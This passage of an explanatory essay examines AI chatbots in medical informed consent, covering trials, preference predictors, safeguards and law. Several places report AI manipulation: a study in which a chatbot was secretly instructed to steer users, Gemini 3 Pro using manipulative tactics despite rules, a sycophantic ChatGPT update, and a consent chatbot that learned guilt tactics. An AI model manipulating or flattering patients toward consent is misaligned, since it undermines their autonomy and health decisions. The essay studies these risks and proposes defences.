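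Each patient may also be better off with the chatbot even as doctors learn less from patients as a group. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each user, but the users' correlated mistakes can leave society worse off.

Patients' objections had common sources long before chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence. From October 2013 to March 2014, British newspapers and broadcasters heavily covered a dispute about the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol. In *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016) found that patients' odds of stopping the drug were 11% to 12% higher than expected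 after the coverage. The increase was larger among older patients and those who had taken statins for longer, and it disappeared after six months. A family doctor who saw several patients give up statins that spring would have been wrong to count each as independent evidence of side effects.

That doctor could at least have read the same newspapers. A chatbot advises each patient privately, although 81% of the users who answered the Sichuan survey said they had told their doctor about the advice. More than 300 million people regularly ask ChatGPT health questions, according to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*. If an update made its answers slightly less favourable to blood-pressure tablets, the gardener's doctor might see several patients in a month who wanted to stop taking them. She would have no news story to link their requests, and some of the patients, like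 the gardener, might really be dizzy.

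## Can AI systems help patients understand, object and refuse?

An AI system could help patients ask more questions and make it easier for them to refuse. Small trials suggest that it can improve patients' understanding and reduce their anxiety, but researchers have hardly begun to study whether it helps them refuse. When many patients get their objections from the same chatbot, doctors learn less from those objections, but still more than if patients had kept them to themselves.

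### What a chatbot can offer a hurried patient

Consent conversations are often short. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, cite a survey of 550 British surgeons in which 49% finished them within ten minutes, and note that hospitals commonly ask for consent on the morning of surgery. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* describes patients in Japan who hesitate to ask questions for fear of burdening busy staff. A chatbot has no other patients waiting, so the gardener could ask it late at night whether her tablets might be making her dizzy, and ask again the next day if she had forgotten the answer.

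Some worries are easier to type than to say. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with health-screening interviews in which participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things, and tried less hard to make a good impression, than those who thought a person was operating it. This could help patients express disagreement with a clinician's recommendation, which is what people in the American surveys most often withheld. A chatbot could help the gardener turn her unease into a sentence to read out at her next appointment, such as "I'd like a lower dose, because a fall would end my gardening."

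*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested something similar on the Google Health App. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults and compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions designed to prepare people for an appointment. People who used the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered the survey straight after using the chatbot, so we don't know whether they asked their doctors anything. All three groups used a chatbot, so the result can inform how to design one but doesn't show whether patients do better with one than without.

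AI can also put medical information into plainer language. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, reviewed 33 studies and found that chatbots' answers were usually accurate but too hard to read. In one study of urology questions, asking for simpler language lowered the reading level of ChatGPT's answers from US twelfth grade to between seventh and eighth grade. But in a study of ear, nose and throat conditions, the simplified answers scored 12% lower for quality, though they were 44% more readable.

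Translation could matter even more to a patient who relies on a relative to interpret, because she could ask about an operation without the relative hearing. This might protect her from the kind of family pressure Miss T faced. But in another study in the review, the quality of chatbots' answers to the same questions differed between English and Spanish, so some patients may get worse information than others.

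An easy-to-read explanation can still leave out the reasons to refuse. Two chatbots that answered questions about eye conditions did not cover adverse events, and AI-written leaflets about painkillers had a more positive tone than the originals. A patient might find such material pleasant to read without learning what they could object to.

### Delegating part of the consent conversation

Hospitals already delegate much of the consent process to junior doctors, who often lack the time or knowledge to do it well. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) ask whether a chatbot could take over some of this work. It would explain the operation, its risks and the alternatives, answer questions and keep a transcript. It could also ask what matters to the patient, which would help doctors identify the risks that the *Montgomery* ruling requires them to discuss. A doctor would still have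 to judge whether the patient had capacity and was choosing voluntarily, and would remain responsible for the consent.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, describe a four-stage version. A doctor first talks to the patient about her goals and values. The patient then uses the chatbot at home for as long as she likes. The chatbot writes a report on her questions, her concerns and anything she seems not to have understood, and the doctor discusses these with her before confirming her consent. Because the doctor goes first, the clinic has a record of what the patient wanted before the chatbot could influence her. If her goals have changed by the last stage, the doctor can ask why.

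A patient may tell a chatbot about her drinking or her doubts about the surgeon because the conversation feels private. But if she knows that the surgeon will read a report of it, she may be as guarded as she would be in the clinic. Letting her choose what to pass on would protect her privacy, but the surgeon might then miss her most important objection.

To find out what the public thinks of such a system, Allen and colleagues surveyed 416 adults in the UK and analysed the answers of the 376 who passed their attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read about Robin, a fictional patient who needs an operation to remove the gallbladder, and the same consent conversation. About a third learned that Robin had talked to the surgeon, about a third to a junior doctor and about a third to Consent-GPT. The last two columns of the table give the median agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, that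 Robin would be justified in suing the hospital after a complication.

| Robin talked to | Consent was valid (agree) | Consent was valid (strongly agree) | Would be satisfied with the process | Suing justified if the risk was mentioned | Suing justified if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | 98% | 86% | 97% | 10 | 75 |
| A junior doctor | 96% | 89% | 93% | 10 | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 88% | 63% | 60% | 20 | 81 |

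Most participants accepted the chatbot's version as valid consent, but many would not have been satisfied with it themselves. When considering a lawsuit, they cared much more about whether someone had mentioned the risk than about who had obtained consent. GPT-4 wrote the conversation that every participant read, so nearly all of those who thought it came from a doctor were satisfied with a machine's explanation.

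The groups differed in more than whether a doctor or an app advised Robin. Robin had ten minutes with a doctor in person on the morning of the operation, but could use the app at any time in the two weeks before it. The extra time should have counted in the app's favour, so the results may underestimate how much people dislike AI involvement. But some may have objected mainly to losing the face-to-face meeting. Robin signed the form in every version, so the study doesn't show whether people would take seriously a patient's refusal given to a chatbot. Allen and colleagues recommend that hospitals compare how often patients refuse when AI seeks their consent and when human staff do.

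### What the trials have measured

Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, tested a cautious form of AI-supported consent with 60 patients awaiting knee replacement at a Chinese hospital. Half had the usual consent conversation. For the other half, doctors shortened the patients' questions to 20 words or fewer, had assistants type them into ChatGPT, and then checked and explained the answers. Average anxiety scores began at about 13.5 out of 21 in both groups and fell to 10.5 in the ChatGPT group and 12.8 in the other after the conversation. The ChatGPT group also rated their preoperative education higher, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.4.

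These patients may have been calmer because they understood more, because they trusted two sources that agreed, or because the conversation lasted longer. The researchers did not record how long the conversations took, and they asked patients to rate the education they received but did not test their knowledge. A patient can also be calm because nobody has told her about a serious risk, but that probably wasn't the reason here, since three surgeons gave ChatGPT's answers to common questions nearly perfect marks.

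The trial could not show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's decision, because Gan and colleagues reported results only for patients who completed the surgery. This would have excluded any patient who learned enough to refuse the operation. One patient did leave the ChatGPT group over unspecified "consent issues".

Two earlier trials in the review by Dababneh and colleagues come closer to measuring understanding. In one, patients who asked an early GPT model about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood the procedure's risks better than patients who had the usual conversation with a doctor. In the other, doctors thought that men who had used ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation understood the procedure better, and these men's consultations averaged 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the comparison group. The consultations may have been shorter because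 the men had already dealt with the basic questions, but the men also had less time to raise objections.

The review reports no refusal rates, but its search covered only studies up to February 2025. Later studies have focused on other questions. For example, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) set out to measure hip-replacement patients' preferences and satisfaction in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*. Many trials may also start too late to observe refusals, since people who enrol in a study of preoperative education have usually already agreed to the operation. In *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, 75 people having surgery for urinary stones learned about the operation from ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot or a urologist, and none dropped out.

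Allen, Levy and Wilkinson suggest that chatbots might increase refusals because patients would feel less social pressure to go ahead, which could be an improvement. In the earlier example of 100 patients offered a knee operation, 38 refused, and 8 accepted an operation that did not suit them. If privacy allowed four of those eight to refuse, refusals would rise to 42 and the clinic's score would rise from 4.6 to 5.0. But if the chatbot frightened off four of the 62 who had accepted, whether or not the operation suited them, refusals would also rise to 42, but the score would fall to about 4.3. A trial would therefore need to record how many patients refused, why they refused, and whether they understood what they were declining.

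### Helping patients work out what they want

A patient may understand an operation and still not know whether she wants it. The philosophers Dominic Wilkinson and Neil Levy argue that people need support from others to make autonomous decisions, much as builders need scaffolding. Someone buying a house consults relatives, websites and a lawyer, but a patient often has to decide after a single conversation with a doctor. With Allen, they propose that a language model could provide some of this support by helping patients "give precision" to their values. The gardener might start by saying she wants to stay independent, then work out through conversation that she would accept a slightly higher risk of stroke for a lower risk of falling.

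A chatbot's questions may shape a patient's answers. Asking first about the grandchildren she hopes to see grow up may lead her to favour a longer life, while starting with her garden may lead her to give length of life less weight. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson acknowledge this risk, particularly when a patient is forming her values as she chooses. They suggest showing patients several ways of weighing competing values and asking them to explain their reasoning in their own words.

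How much a system can steer a patient depends partly on the style of conversation. Zohny and colleagues took four styles from a 1992 paper by Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel and asked GPT-4 to write a conversation in each. The patient was a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that had not spread. The table describes each style and the main opportunity it seems to give an AI system to steer the patient.

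| Style | What the doctor does | Main opportunity to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Recommends what the doctor thinks best and urges the patient to accept it | Open pressure towards one treatment |
| Informative | Gives the facts and leaves the choice to the patient | Choosing which facts to give and how to word them |
| Interpretive | Also helps the patient discover what she values | Leading questions and slanted summaries |
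| Deliberative | Also discusses which health-related values are worth pursuing, and may try to persuade her | Arguments aimed at her goals themselves |

The paternalistic doctor in GPT-4's conversation recommended a mastectomy as the best chance of a complete recovery. Fisher's 20-year trial had found that women lived about as long after having only the lump removed, with or without radiotherapy, as after a mastectomy. None of the extracts printed in the paper, including the informative one, mentions this. The omission matters more in the informative style, because a patient who hears a firm recommendation at least knows it is an opinion.

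Only the interpretive and deliberative styles are meant to help patients work out their ends, and GPT-4's interpretive conversation shows how this can go wrong. The patient said that her children were her priority and that she wanted to keep working. The doctor then asked how she felt about chemotherapy, and mentioned its side effects but not that it might help her live to see her children grow up. She replied that she was worried about side effects. The doctor summarised this as "you prefer to avoid chemotherapy if possible due to its severe side effects", and she agreed, so her worry had become a preference in three exchanges without any obvious pressure.

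The deliberative style gives a system the most scope to influence the patient, because it allows the system to argue that she should want something else. GPT-4 hardly did this in the printed extracts. As the deliberative doctor, it mostly asked the patient which values mattered to her and then suggested a treatment to match, much as it had done as the interpretive doctor. The instructions alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave.

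GPT-4 wrote both the doctor's words and the patient's, so these demonstration conversations do not show how it would respond to a patient's unexpected replies. Zohny and colleagues did not test the styles on real people. They suggest letting patients choose a style, but warn that people might choose one that reinforces their existing habits. Someone who tends to defer to experts might pick a paternalistic chatbot and defer even more. The researchers also suggest a chatbot that plays devil's advocate, which could help patients who are inclined to agree as well as those who refuse.

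Without such instructions, models seem to fall short even of a good informative doctor. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* found that they leave people room to decide but seldom draw them out. Two experts rated 12 conversations in which people playing patients had asked three older models for advice. In one of the better conversations, a model suggested working out the cause of a stomach ache "together" and asked whether the user had tried smaller meals. When the user promised to try, the model sent an empty reply, and the user had to ask whether to see a doctor. The sample is too small to show how common such lapses are, and newer models may ask better questions. Still, a chatbot that only leaves room for objections won't help a patient who hasn't yet worked out what her objection is.

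### Predicting what a patient would choose

Conversation can't help a patient who is unconscious, as Miss T was by the time her case reached court. In many countries, a relative or other representative must then try to make the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a review of research in which these representatives got the patient's choice wrong about a third of the time. Patients can leave written instructions, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most don't, and that the instructions often don't cover what happens.

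A patient preference predictor would estimate which treatment a patient would choose when she cannot answer for herself. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the version that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate the patient's choice from the answers of people like her.

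In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version tailored to the individual patient. Developers would further train a language model on material the patient had produced, such as her social media posts, so that it could estimate how she would answer a question about treatment.

Rid and Wendler believe that a survey-based predictor would be at least as accurate as relatives. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* adds that such predictors may do better than estranged relatives or court-appointed representatives, who often do no better than chance. But overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. Suppose 70 out of 100 people like the patient would refuse a ventilator. A model that predicted refusal for everybody would be right 70% of the time, about as often as relatives are, but wrong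 about all 30 people who wanted to be kept alive. A personalised predictor should be able to identify some of those 30, but evidence about the survey-based model can't show whether it would.

Part of the case for prediction is that deciding without it is so hard on families. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* stresses the distress of relatives who feel solely responsible for a decision that may end someone's life. It argues that the patient's preferences matter most when no treatment is clearly best on medical grounds. A predictor might also expose a relative who was passing off their own wishes as the patient's. If Miss T had written to friends that she did not share her mother's faith, the doctors might have learned this from a model trained on her messages.

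*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects to the survey-based version because decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not statistics about people of the same age or race, and it calls the personalised version either unhelpful or unnecessary. A personalised predictor would be unnecessary if the gardener had once told a friend by email that she would never want a ventilator, because her family could read the email. It would be unhelpful if she had written only about her beans, because the model would have to guess.

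Even a full record of someone's past may mislead a model that predicts their choices. A healthy woman might write that life on dialysis would be unbearable, without foreseeing that she might adapt to it. The model should predict what she would choose in her present condition, but she may never have written anything while in that condition. If an app has changed her priorities over a year, the model will also learn the priorities the app gave her.

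Predicting whether a patient will object is no substitute for asking her when she can still answer. Suppose the gardener has taken her tablets for five years without complaint. A model trained on her records and messages would confidently predict that she will keep taking them. If she stands up from weeding tomorrow and feels dizzy for the first time, she may have a new reason to object, but the prediction won't change until she tells somebody.

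Relying on predictions would also make their mistakes harder to find. Suppose a clinic has a predictor that is correct for 90 of every 100 patients, and stops asking the patients it predicts will agree. Some of the ten it gets wrong would have refused, but the clinic would treat them anyway and record no refusals. If developers trained the next version on those records, it would become more confident in the same mistakes.

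The law of consent wouldn't allow the clinic to do this to patients with capacity. But a doctor could use a prediction to start a conversation, for example by asking the gardener, "You've always said you wanted to avoid a stroke at all costs. Is that still true?" The gardener can then say no.

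## What safeguards could keep a patient's refusal independent?

Clinics could prevent most pressure after a refusal with a few simple rules. Misleading advice before a decision is harder to prevent, because someone has to notice what the advice left out. Gradual changes in what a patient wants are harder still, and neither the law nor any published design deals with them well. Every safeguard also has a drawback, and the most serious is that some patients will go without useful treatment because nobody corrects a mistake.

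### Rules for the chatbot and the clinic

The table lists five rules that a clinic could adopt.

| Rule | Helps most against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reward the system for obtaining consent | Pressure, misleading advice and preference shaping, by removing an incentive for them | Developers lose a signal that is easy to measure |
| Don't return to a settled refusal unprompted | Pressure after a refusal | Some false beliefs go uncorrected |
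| Let one system or person inform the patient and another record the decision | Pressure after a refusal | Staff time and repeated questions |
| Have a clinician review the conversation | Misleading advice | Staff time and less privacy |
| Offer an independent second opinion | Misleading advice, and sometimes preference shaping | Delay and expense |

Neither developers nor hospitals should use how often patients sign consent forms to train or choose a chatbot. A hospital that tries two chatbots and keeps the one whose patients sign more often is selecting for persuasiveness, even if neither developer used signatures in training. Developers could instead reward a chatbot when patients can afterwards explain the operation, its risks and the alternatives, whatever they decide. A chatbot might then learn to coach patients on the test questions, so these should cover the reasons to refuse as thoroughly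 as the reasons to accept.

The second rule needs a definition of "settled". A patient who says no because she wrongly thinks recovery takes two years has not yet made an informed refusal, and her doctor should correct her. The clinic could treat a refusal as settled once the patient has said in her own words what she is declining and what she expects to happen without it, and a clinician has corrected any factual mistakes. After that, the chatbot would discuss the treatment again only if she raised it or if something relevant changed, such as her health or the treatments available. She could also choose a date to review her decision.

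Some patients will still refuse by mistake. In the knee operation example, correcting most of the mistaken refusals still left about one patient in 100 without an operation that would have suited her. She can ask for it next year, but a patient with a curable cancer who believes that a diet will cure it may not be able to wait that long. A strict rule would prevent the chatbot from telling her she is wrong. When a refusal could be fatal, the clinic could have a doctor contact the patient once more. This would put some pressure on her, but far less than a program that can ask every night.

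In their paper on paediatric consent, Allen and colleagues list five design principles. A system should give clear, accurate information without applying pressure. It should watch for distress and refer the patient to a clinician, and it should document why she refuses and how she behaves in the conversation. It should respond differently depending on who has the legal right to decide, and help the child, family and staff communicate while respecting confidentiality. Allen and colleagues also want a clinician to review every consent conversation, with software flagging warning signs such as a child who keeps asking about the same risk, or who wants to change earlier answers after talking to her family.

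These principles might expose the kind of family pressure that Miss T faced. They offer less protection from the chatbot itself, because none of them limits how often it may ask. The detailed record is also a risk, because a persuasive system could use notes on when a patient hesitated and what frightens her to change her mind.

One safeguard is to separate informing the patient from recording her decision. The chatbot could explain the operation, and a nurse who has not seen its notes could later ask the patient for her decision. If the chatbot never receives the answer, it can't target patients who refused. A second chatbot could record decisions more cheaply than a nurse, but it would be a poor check if it ran on the same model as the first. Separating the two steps would also make patients repeat themselves, and some of what they told the chatbot would never reach the nurse.

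Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, warn that clinician review may become hurried or routine. They propose that hospitals write a charter before using any language model, naming who is responsible for each foreseeable failure. They class helping with consent as a high-risk use, and want the hospital to tell patients that AI is shaping how they receive the information. The hospital would also track how often reviewers override the system, how long they take, and whether they come to agree with it almost every time. The vendor would have to announce any change to the model, and the hospital would then test it again. This testing would catch an update like the one that made ChatGPT sycophantic only if it included a test for sycophancy. No hospital has yet tried the charter.

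Reviewers may also repeat the mistake of Ms B's doctors, who questioned her refusal more than her agreement. A clinic should therefore review a random sample of acceptances as carefully as refusals. But even at five minutes each, 100 reviews would take more than eight hours.

A second opinion can let the patient hear what the chatbot left out, if the second adviser forms a view before reading the chatbot's summary. An adviser who already knows the patient is more likely to detect preference shaping. A doctor who remembers how the gardener used to talk about her beans could notice a change that a stranger would miss. The clinic should also offer second opinions to patients who accept treatment, since otherwise the offer becomes one more attempt to change a refuser's mind, but many health systems could not afford to offer them so widely.

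### Warning patients about manipulation

Software could also warn patients during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested such an interface on 488 American adults who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, for example about money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer all of them towards a harmful conclusion. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Labels then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click on a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

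Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal among those who saw no warnings, and 3.3 points, or 78% less, among those who saw them. The warnings don't seem to have made people especially combative. People who saw them still went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%.

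A clinic would struggle to reproduce this result, because the labels came from the chatbot's plan. The researchers had told it to choose a tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels hardly matched those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A chatbot that became manipulative through training might have no such plan to display, and its private notes might sound as caring as those in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

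Warnings can also make people distrust good advice. If a warning label appeared beside a true statement about strokes, the gardener might ignore the statement. Smith and colleagues could not measure the effect of such false alarms because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. They also cite earlier research in which people felt more pressure to follow biased advice after learning about the bias.

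Each participant had only one conversation and sent seven to ten messages, but patients who use a health app for a year might stop noticing the labels. "Well done" might not get a label at all, though a running summary of how often the app had praised good readings could help the gardener see what the app was encouraging.

### What to measure besides refusals

A hospital that introduces a chatbot needs to measure more than the refusal rate. If refusals fall, the chatbot may have corrected patients' mistakes, worn patients down or changed what they want, all of which reduced refusals in the knee operation example. A steady rate is not reassuring either, since patients may be making new mistakes as fast as they correct old ones.

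It could count reversals by asking patients for a provisional answer before they use the chatbot and a final answer afterwards. In the same example, an adviser who corrected 80% of the mistakes in both directions would turn about five refusals into acceptances and about six acceptances into refusals, raising refusals from 38 to about 40. An adviser who wore down half of the refusers would turn 19 refusals into acceptances and no acceptances into refusals. A strongly one-sided pattern is therefore a reason to read the transcripts. But asking for a provisional answer may lead some patients to stick to it.

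Later regret can reveal operations that patients did not really want. The hospital should also follow up the patients who refused, because some will wish they had accepted. But regret takes months to appear, and it may be an insensitive measure, since decision aids hardly changed it in the Cochrane review. Patients whose priorities the chatbot has changed may have no regrets.

A third test is to vary the wording. Suppose the hospital randomly gives patients one of two fair descriptions of the operation, and 62% accept after the first but 50% after the second. At least 12 in 100 patients would have answered differently with the other description. If that gap is wider among patients who use the chatbot, their answers have come to depend more on the adviser. Both descriptions would have to be good enough to give any patient, which limits how much the hospital can vary them.

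The hospital could also compare patients who were randomly offered the chatbot with patients who weren't. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real change in the refusal rate, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates in the two groups. To detect a fall from 38% to 19%, the hospital needs about 85 patients in each group. To detect a fall from 38% to 33% it needs about 1,400, so a single clinic would notice crude pressure long before it noticed subtle influence. The comparison would also cost the second group whatever help the chatbot gives. And patients whom the hospital doesn't offer a chatbot may be using another one at home, which would make the two groups more alike.

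The hospital could look for preference shaping by recording both groups' goals at the start and again each year. If app users came to care more about their readings and the other patients did not, the app would probably be responsible. Someone would still have to decide whether the change was welcome.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban, though Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, notes that they are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only when four conditions hold together:

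- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by substantially impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

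The guidelines cover manipulation that nobody intended, including by systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, as the imaginary consent chatbot learned to use guilt. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities.

The fourth condition makes the ban a weak protection for refusals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban's underlying goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions, but interfering with that ability is not enough to break the law. *Recital 29* on the European Commission's website, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says significant harms include "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or finances, and that the harm may build up over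 time.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the long-term health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. By the same reasoning, an app could probably manipulate the gardener into taking her tablets if they were good for her health on balance. Under the law of consent, however, a health benefit doesn't justify overriding a competent patient's refusal. Ms B's doctors treated her unlawfully even though the treatment was keeping her alive.

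Recital 29 adds that the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards. It gives explicit consent as an example of those standards. A hospital could hardly use this to defend a chatbot that manipulates patients into consenting, because the manipulation would cast doubt on their consent.

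Another reason the ban fits gradual preference shaping badly is that the Act refers to distorting people's "behaviour". While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, urged lawmakers to add preferences because preferences and behaviour influence each other, but the final text still refers only to behaviour. The guidelines do mention influence on how people form values and opinions, but a regulator would still have to identify a decision the system had distorted and a significant harm likely to follow.

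EU consumer law may help where the AI Act does not, because it forbids misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. The European Commission points out that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, a company can mislead people even with accurate information, depending on how it presents it. So a company might break consumer law if its app told the gardener ten true things about strokes and nothing about falls.

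The AI Act will also require hospitals that use high-risk systems to take steps such as arranging human oversight and keeping logs. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is unclear whether a chatbot that only explains an operation would count as high-risk.

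Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited companies from designing or advertising AI systems in ways that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Honest companies can comply with little effort, and the law may stop patients from mistaking a sales pitch for a doctor's opinion. But a program clearly identified as AI can still repeat its question forty times or gradually change what a patient cares about.

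### What developers promise

Developers' own rules go further on paper. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, warn against steering users by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. This warning would cover an adviser who never mentions falls, even if no significant harm followed.

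But companies can rewrite these documents at any time, and patients can't easily enforce them. Models also don't always follow their instructions. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative tactics despite a rule against deceiving anyone. Strict rules could also keep a model from telling the gardener plainly that stopping her tablets raises her risk of a stroke.

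### A moratorium on AI in research consent

Law professor Jennifer Bard argues in *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (2023) that the United States should ban persuasive AI from the process of obtaining consent for medical research. US law protects research participants more strictly than patients, because researchers run studies to gain knowledge rather than to help the people in them. An ethics board must approve recruiters' materials before they are presented to potential participants. Bard argues that a board can't do this for a system that adapts to each person. It might appear as a prominent scientist to one person and a film star to another, or take on the manner of someone the person trusts.

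Drug companies also have strong reasons to use whatever recruitment methods work, since finding trial participants is often the slowest part of developing a drug. Bard adds that regulators are pressing them to enrol more Black participants, some of whom may stay away because of racial discrimination they have experienced in health care. Their reluctance is feedback that hospitals can use to correct how they treat patients. If a persuasive system overcame it, enrolment would improve, but hospitals would have less reason to fix the causes of the distrust.

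The main reply is that consent is already poor without AI. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical considerations if AI tools are used for informed consent*, reports that people in clinical trials often struggle to understand the forms. Recruiters can also manipulate people without AI. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, examined how researchers can exploit people's decision-making habits without coercing them. Allen and colleagues defend chatbots in paediatrics on similar grounds.

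This reply is right that under a moratorium, people would go on signing forms they don't understand. But it doesn't show that AI would improve matters, or address Bard's point about advance approval. A narrower restriction might keep much of the benefit. A chatbot could answer questions using only text approved by the ethics board, while a person invited people to take part and recorded their decisions. The answers would be less personal, but the board would know what the chatbot could say.

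The case for a moratorium is weaker for ordinary treatment, where the patient herself could benefit from a better explanation. A ban on clinics' chatbots would also not affect the ones that patients consult at home.

### Refusing a doctor's use of AI

Some patients may accept the treatment but not the AI. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, discuss a patient who asks her doctor not to use a language model in deciding how to treat her. They think her claim is strong if she wants to keep her data from an outside company or make sure a person oversees important decisions, but weaker if she wants the hospital to maintain a complete service without AI, which would take staff, time and equipment. They compare the model to a trainee who helps with an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing about the trainee's involvement, but it isn't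 a separate treatment they can accept or decline.

In their view, a doctor should find out what worries the patient, explain which uses of AI are avoidable, and respect her wishes where this is safe and feasible. They also warn against treating her as irrational, since she may have good grounds for doubting the model if its developers had little data on people like her.

Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* criticizes the assumption in another paper on disclosure that AI will inevitably become routine in care. It gives the analogy of an intruder who announces that he is here to stay, which is no reason to let him. This is a fair objection to arguments from inevitability, but Temsah and colleagues limit the right to refuse mainly because of its cost to the hospital, which the objection doesn't address.

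It may be worth accepting some of this burden, because other safeguards depend on some doctors working without AI. If the gardener's doctor and the doctor who gives her a second opinion consult the same model, both may leave out the same information. A hospital could have a few doctors regularly work without a model to maintain that skill, and offer them to patients who object to AI or want an independent view. Temsah and colleagues warn that doctors may lose this skill as AI becomes normal, and that patients who opt out may wait longer or receive a less thorough review of their records. The hospital would need to track how these patients fare so that refusing AI does not lead to worse care.
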